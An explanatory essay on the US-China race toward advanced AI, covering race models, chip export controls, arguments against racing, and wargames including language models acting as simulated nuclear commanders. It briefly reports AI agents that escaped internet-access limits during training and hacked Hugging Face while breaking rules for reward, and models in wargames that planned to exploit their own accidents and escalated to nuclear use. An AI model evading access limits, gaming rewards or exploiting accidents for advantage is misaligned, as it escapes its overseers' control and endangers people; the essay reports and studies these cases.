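In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission offered little evidence that China's government had a comparable programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the Pentagon, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

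Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge University researcher, made this a central criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 manuscript that Abiri cites. He argues that American commentators, companies and officials spread the story of a race to superintelligence when there was little sign that China's leaders were pursuing it. The story is dangerous because it can come true. If the United States announces a race and tries to slow China down, Chinese leaders have more reason to start racing. One American example of the story, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, appeared five months before the commission's proposal.

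The criticism applies only to the race for superintelligence. China's 2017 AI plan openly embraced competition in AI as a whole. The race is also harder to dismiss now than in 2024 because the Chinese model Kimi K3 performs strongly, though a company can build a strong language model without a state plan for superintelligence.

By 2025 the race argument had reached the highest levels of the American government. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In the same speech, he accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. His warning about regulation is a business argument that would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

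### Rules that survived the argument

The clearest attempt to turn the race argument into law failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, after some Republicans objected that it would weaken child protection and states' rights.

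Trump tried again in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order described the United States as "in a race with adversaries". But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states continued to legislate. New York finalised its RAISE Act in 2026. From January 2027, the act will require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These are mainly disclosure duties, which slow a company down much less than having to get approval before release. The race argument may therefore have helped keep the laws modest, though ordinary lobbying could have done the same.

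Some laboratories have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access during a training run. Amodei promised that month to slow Anthropic's most advanced work. Both companies had Chinese competitors close behind, so fear of China did not outweigh every other concern. A pause can also protect a company from lawsuits and bad publicity, and unlike a law, it lasts only as long as the company wants.

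China has more binding national AI rules than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and other generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms and require labels on AI-generated material. These rules weaken the claim that any American safeguard would let an unregulated rival win. But the Chinese government also uses them for censorship, requiring chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so they are a poor measure of how much China worries about dangerous AI.

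China has softened its rules too. The draft of the 2023 measures required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate. The final version also exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public. Rivalry probably played some part, because regulators wanted Chinese companies to compete in a technology that American companies then led. But China's economy was also weak, and the government needed growth. The rules do not cover the PLA's own systems, and China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

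## Does racing make unsafe AI more likely?

Opponents of AI rules argue that a country that slows down for safety will lose to one that doesn't. Researchers have examined this claim with game-theoretic "race models", in which competitors trade safety for speed. Nobody can measure the quantities in these models, so the models cannot forecast the chance of a disaster. But they help identify when racing makes competitors careless, and whether a large lead over China, the remedy many American strategists favour, would make them more careful.

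### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

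A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Even a ruthless team has a selfish reason to take some care, because a disaster hurts every team equally.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only with a safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the rival, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back if:

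s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ/e

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the rival will cut its own and overtake. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

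With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a leader with a safety of 0.25 leaves its rival with 0.05 whether the rival competes or holds back. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could win with a safety just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. The leader would then have to cut its precautions to get back in front. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit, Δ/e (the lead divided by the enmity), but leave out the algebra and explain only that, at this level, the rival's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

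### Why knowing the rival's position can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a great deal compared with taking risks. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
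|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rival's, because they then have no reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that knows only its own strength will take risks with safety if it is weak. But a weak team usually wins only if the other is weak too, so this danger shrinks quickly as skill becomes more important. When the teams know both positions, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are highly capable.

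The comparison depends on how much the teams dislike each other. In the bottom row, where they dislike each other less, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge. Outside the model, rivals who hide their progress will also find it harder to trust each other or reach an agreement.

The number of competitors also affects the risk. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1 and the teams have full knowledge, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

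### When luck also decides the race

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker competitor a chance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, which confirms the earlier result as a special case.

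More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, and harder when they learn they are close. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge was more dangerous than partial knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above 6. The warning about too much information therefore applies to highly decisive races between hostile rivals, but often not to other races.

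Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the Soviet bluff led the United States to race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is not an independent test of the model.

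Their other main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results. Once the Americans were confident that a bomb would work, they sharply increased spending and pressed ahead with the first test. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists remained worried until after the test. If AI follows the same pattern, competitors will take more risks as they become surer of how to build superintelligence.

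Later work also casts doubt on the idea that a larger lead always helps. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2021) studied when states use a dangerous technology before they have learned to make it safe. The trailing state waits until it has caught up if it is weak or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it may use the technology early because it has little hope of winning otherwise. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger lead lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In the simpler model, a larger lead lowers the risk at any level of hostility.

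The leading country can also use its advantage to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with the country that is behind, which agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither very large nor very small.

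### Holding a lead and spending it

Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly on safety grounds. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it when AI became dangerous. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the leader might pause for six months or devote much of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. He thought a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", partly by denying rivals the chips they need.

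The formula Δ/e supports the basic idea, since doubling the lead in the first example cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. But the benefit disappears if extending the lead raises enmity by the same proportion. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so the risk is 50%. The leader then doubles its lead by cutting off its rival's supplies, and the rival comes to fear the leader's victory twice as much. The lead is now 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so the risk is still 50%. If enmity rises by a larger proportion than the lead, the policy makes a disaster more likely.

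The leading team's nearest competitor may also be another American company. In the model, safety depends on the gap between the two strongest teams, and for most of the past few years both have been American companies. A longer lead over China would give OpenAI and Anthropic little room to slow down if each still feared the other. They may mind losing to each other less than losing to China, which would ease the pressure to race. But a national lead helps safety only if the leading companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

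The leader must also want to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of AI dominance while showing little concern about alignment. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 suggests that American companies will sometimes slow down for safety, but the pause was not part of a national plan for using the lead.

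### Can chip controls keep the lead?

The US tries to hold China back mainly through the chip export controls it began in 2022, and these have probably hindered Chinese companies somewhat. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

But companies could work around the early rules. Nvidia designed a chip called the H800 to comply with them, and Chinese companies bought large numbers before the United States banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024.

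Smuggling also gets AI chips past US export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Even 140,000 chips would be enough for several large training runs, but smuggled chips are more expensive and harder to assemble into one big data centre.

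The US government has also repeatedly loosened the controls. It now lets Nvidia ship the H200, a much more capable chip than the H800, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The controls are also harder to evaluate because their strictness has changed several times.

In November 2026, Washington tightened its restrictions on remote access to chips. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country and train its model over the internet, as a White House official accused Moonshot of doing in Thailand. Customs checks can't catch this because the chips never enter China. Data-centre owners can stop it only if they know who is really renting their machines, and a customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere. The new rules cannot yet have had much effect on Chinese models,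 because a frontier model takes months to train.

The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Scharre's estimate is similar, though Kimi K3 suggests that the gap may since have narrowed. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of the average lead and exceed the smallest gap.

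These figures do not show how much of the lead is due to the controls. American companies were ahead before 2022 and invested more. A follower can also catch up more cheaply than a leader can advance, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chip controls do not prevent this if the stronger model is available online.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese factories could probably make good enough AI chips in a few years, so he did not expect chips to be China's main obstacle. He also thought China could build power plants faster than the United States. He worried more about theft. If Chinese spies copied a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), years of export controls would make little difference.

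The controls have also provoked retaliation, probably including China's 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States. In the model's terms, the controls probably increase both the lead and enmity. They may still reduce the danger overall, especially if they are strict enough to keep China far behind, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

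In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions used to justify racing, but argue that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, enough even to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act to survive.

If both assumptions hold, China would have reason to steal the American technology or attack the project. Good security would reduce theft but make an attack more tempting. The United States could avoid the dilemma if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. Keeping the project secret would also work, but would be difficult because the data centres would use so much power. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but only in a close race, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

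The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. Its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to give one country such an advantage before others caught up, leaving researchers little time to check whether their methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system would have enormous power at home, so even a controlled American superintelligence could end American democracy.

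The argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and overwhelming advantage from AI. Someone who expects only a modest advantage can reject it, because China would have less reason to attack, but that person also has less reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case but put more weight on safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails them. And alignment would not prevent every catastrophe, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help a dictator or give a rival a reason to start a war.

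Both pairs of researchers use simple games to compare racing with restraint. The numbers below are payoffs to one state, and only their order is meant to be realistic.

| This state | Its rival | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the view of those who favour racing | The same, with the dangers of a race added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 4 | 4 |
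| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Those who favour racing see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Adding the dangers of a race makes that outcome worse but does not change the best choice. A state still gets more by racing alone (4) than by holding back together (3), and more by racing together (1) than by holding back alone (0). To show that racing is not the best choice, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also have to show that winning alone is worth less than it seems.

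Some argue that winning the AI race may well be less valuable than expected. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, might require AI that is many generations ahead instead of one. Spies could copy a model's weights long before a country gained such a lead, because American laboratories reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would stop a determined state. Military strength might also continue to depend mainly on how many drones and other weapons a country can make, and China is strong in manufacturing. But those who make this argument accept that an intelligence explosion could produce a large lead quickly, so the value of winning remains uncertain.

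In Katzke and Futerman's version, which they call a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. That threshold would rise to 50% if the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2. The result therefore depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, which nobody knows.

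Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while waiting carries a 20% risk that China will build it first. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it first to 5% would reverse the choice. Restraint would therefore depend on each government being able to check what the other was doing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

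Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of a race into defeat, war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country could lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might accept a similar risk if they saw that an intelligence explosion had begun in the rival country.

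Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger, because it could endanger everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. They also cite investigations of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. The hack shows that a leading company could not fully control its own agents, but the same thing could happen at a company with no foreign rivals, so it does not establish that competition with China was the reason.

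Rendall and colleagues direct much of their criticism at Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. They think both steps could fail. They suggest sharing alignment methods instead, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would help even if the two countries continued to compete, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. In the race model, sharing would let every team give up less to make its AI safe.

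### Is China racing to superintelligence?

These arguments all depend on what China is trying to do. In 2024 even Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI. His recommendation that the United States plan for a full Chinese effort was based on a forecast.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not publicly describe superintelligence as a race they must win. China's main recent policy promotes wider use of AI. In August 2025 its State Council set a goal of getting AI agents and smart devices to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, which a government seeking a secret and decisive lead would be unlikely to allow.

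But some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba sells computing services, so Wu had a commercial reason to promise customers a dramatic future, much as American executives do. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

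The Chinese government also appears to be growing more protective of information about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. This is far milder than the secrecy of a nuclear programme, but it weakens the claim that China treats AI as an ordinary industry.

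Beijing's public statements are limited evidence of whether China is racing to build superintelligence. A government with a secret programme would not announce it, and Beijing benefits from appearing the calmer of the two powers. When it called Amodei's warning about AI "fearmongering", it may have doubted that superintelligence was near, or it may have objected only to American demands for control. It would be stronger evidence of a national race if Beijing took scarce chips from ordinary companies and gave them to one secret project, or stopped companies from publishing their best models.

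The available evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable models, and some say they aim to build superintelligence, while the government supports AI mainly for industry, administration and the military. This is enough to keep pressure on American laboratories. The case for racing is strongest if China would race whatever the United States did, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that it would.

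## Would robotic forces make a crisis more dangerous?

The United States and China could start a war over Taiwan by accident, even without superintelligence. Both are already building drones and uncrewed boats that could meet in the Taiwan Strait within a few years. Critics fear that these machines would make a small clash harder to stop. Others think they would make it less dangerous, because governments care less about losing machines than about losing people.

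American and Chinese robotic forces have never fought each other, so most of the evidence comes from war games, in which people play commanders or leaders in an invented crisis. More recently, researchers have also put language models in these roles.

### Twenty seconds in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose China holds a large naval exercise around Taiwan and the United States sends armed uncrewed boats to watch. An American admiral would probably keep a ship with 100 sailors at a distance. With nobody aboard, the boats go in close, and China sends armed drones to shadow them. Both governments take more risks because losing a robot is less politically damaging than losing people.

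At night a Chinese drone drops towards one of the boats, because it is programmed to follow foreign vessels closely. The boat's software classifies this as an attack and jams the drone's radio link. The drone's software treats jamming as hostile and fires. The boat fires back and hits a Chinese fishing boat, killing six people. Both machines followed their rules, but because each side kept its software secret, neither side's engineers had been able to test theirs against the other's.

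All this takes twenty seconds. An American operator is supervising the boat and could stop it, but she needs most of that time to understand what is happening and has none left to call a superior. According to CNAS (2021), both Chinese and American scholars have suggested that AI could make combat too fast for humans to control. The Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars".

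Washington then tells Beijing that the killings were a software error. Beijing cannot easily tell whether this is true, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The United States could support its claim by sharing the boat's code and records, but China would also learn from them how to defeat the boat.

By morning both militaries are on alert. Hundreds of American attack drones are stored on islands within range of Chinese missiles, as a plan like Hellscape might require. China would gain by destroying the drones on the ground, so the United States would have a reason to launch them first. Crewed aircraft at exposed bases create the same pressure to strike early. Drones could even reduce that pressure if they were cheap enough to spread over many sites.

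The software caused the clash in this example, but the two governments would still have hours or days to decide what to do next. Machine speed alone would turn the clash into a war only if the governments had also let software make larger decisions, such as whether to attack the other side's bases.

### How officers respond to losing a drone

The most careful experiments on robots in a crisis are partly reassuring. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience, randomly assigned to small teams that played American planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a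 response.

None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that none of them would be a drone team was 1 in 35. The teams' discussions suggest why they differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and bringing the bodies home.

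Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot survived.

Some real incidents fit the idea that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.

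But the players were all on the American side, and they had lost only one unarmed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. In another game, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which makes sense if they expected little retaliation. In *Game of Drones*, an earlier summary of his theory, he predicted that drones would make clashes more frequent but less intense.

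Even if robots made each clash less likely to lead to war, more frequent clashes could cancel out that benefit. If robots tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each would lead to war, the overall risk would still rise by about half. Nobody has measured either effect for the United States and China.

The experiments also cover only the loss of machines, not deaths caused by them. In the Taiwan Strait example, both governments could probably ignore the lost drone, but China would find it much harder to ignore the deaths of six fishermen.

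### RAND's game with thinking machines

In 2020 RAND published an exploratory study based on a war game in which both sides had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side took deliberate steps without realising how its opponent would respond. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has described the game move by move.

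China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to be fully autonomous, and China only watched.

Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players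 said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

The foundation's account emphasizes speed less than RAND's summary does. It attributes the escalation partly to the American players' confusion about the aims of China's AI. Attacks on uncrewed craft also seemed low-risk, which may be why China shot down the aircraft. This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding that people are more willing to attack drones, but here the other side did not respond with restraint.

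RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. China's approach also let it keep the initiative, which would give a real government a reason to copy it.

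Some players in RAND's game gave their systems more autonomy to show resolve. This is a poor signal in practice because a rival can't see a software setting. The game is weak evidence of how often any of this would happen, since RAND did not repeat it with the same players using only crewed forces.

### An AI weapon misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested an incident much like the one above in a war game. The 214 players had backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence and universities, and were divided into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which many small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The teams had to decide how the escorts could use a new AI weapon. In the second half of the game, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice,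 and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews.

The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither made a significant difference to the experts' choices, which depended instead on whether China responded to the misfire by escalating or by trying to preserve the status quo.

Teams that had favoured restraint before the misfire had an estimated 65% chance of responding aggressively afterwards, with a margin of error from 50% to 78%. For teams that had already been aggressive, the estimate was 94%. Even cautious advisers may therefore turn to force after such an accident.

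This does not show that the AI weapon was responsible, because the researchers had no comparison group of teams in which a sailor had made the same mistake. All the teams were also on the side whose weapon had misfired, and they knew it had malfunctioned. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to believe it was a malfunction.

### Language models as commanders

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three OpenAI language models and ran 80 simulated games for each version of the instructions. A single model wrote a whole team's discussion and chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. Of the newer models, GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10 actions and GPT-4o on only 9.

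The models made some odd choices. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's three priorities for the players to its instructions, even though the last priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, unlike the human experts.

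Another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and that their behaviour could resemble an arms race. Those models are now several generations old.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts about a crisis affect an AI model's decision to invade. Chupilkin wrote 640 versions of five invented crises and gave each version to GPT-4o mini 100 times, asking it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to order an invasion. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while heavy casualties and other harmful consequences mattered much less. When he tried other models, average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model could matter more than any single fact about the crisis.

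*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

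Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (twice, by accident) |

In the simulated crises, opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them.

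Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the two effects.

He also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that model knew it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars began when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. In the Taiwan Strait example, Beijing would have the same reason to be suspicious, because Washington might find the accident useful.

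### Would real commanders behave like the models?

Payne's results are a poor forecast of what human leaders would do. Nuclear powers have been through many crises with each other since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, whereas the models used them in most games. Every game had a winner, and the simulation described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The models had nothing to lose, and they may have learned from fiction and strategy books that such games usually escalate. Payne thinks simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason.

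Human players also know that a game is not real, and Lin-Greenberg notes that they may take more risks than in an actual crisis. But officers bring their military training and their feelings about dead colleagues to the game, and a language model has neither, although it can generate text about both.

Simulations with language models are more useful as tests of the models themselves. The PLA wants software that helps commanders decide what to do, and American forces already use AI in planning. Officers might ask a model for advice, so it matters that a model can seem cautious in one test and become aggressive when the scenario has a deadline. Researchers can also repeat such tests thousands of times, which would be impossible with 214 experts. But a commander may ignore the advice, and none of these simulations measured how often that happens.

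Studies of language models are even weaker evidence about the first twenty seconds of an encounter in the Taiwan Strait, because the software that steers a drone and recognises a boat is usually much smaller and narrower than a language model and does not reason about credibility or revenge. To learn how two such systems would interact, engineers would have to run them against each other.

### Early warning and the fear of a first strike

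AI could affect nuclear weapons without controlling them. The World Economic Forum (2018) recalls 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Software that compares data from many sensors might catch such an error. But it would have no data from a real nuclear attack to learn from, and an officer with only minutes to decide might find it harder to disagree with a system that is nearly always right.

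James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that AI advice would be destabilising because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons, but a person who makes the final decision can still depend on software for warning of an attack. As a precedent for automating the decision itself, Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

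AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by helping one country find the other's nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attack only if some of its weapons would survive one, so China, Russia and North Korea keep some of their missiles on mobile launchers, and several countries hide missiles in submarines. Software that searches satellite images or sonar recordings could make these missiles easier to find. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports on RAND workshops with nuclear and AI experts, who concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a country feel much less secure.

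Finding most of the launchers would not be enough for a safe first strike. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and its rival has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the rival would have less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 50%, it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each launcher. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But a single breakthrough, such as access to the network that sends the launchers their orders, could expose them all at once.

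According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such a search, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The country hiding its weapons could, for example, build decoys, move its launchers more often or jam the satellites, which usually costs less than finding every real launcher. The arithmetic above also supports Fearon's argument, because the attacker has to succeed almost every time if the defender needs only a few surviving launchers.

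But Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make a country quick to fire even if the fear were unjustified. Chinese leaders don't know exactly what American software can find. If they thought five launchers were too few to get past American missile defences, they might plan to launch as soon as they saw an attack coming. They would then depend more on the early-warning system and have less time to check whether a warning was another false alarm.

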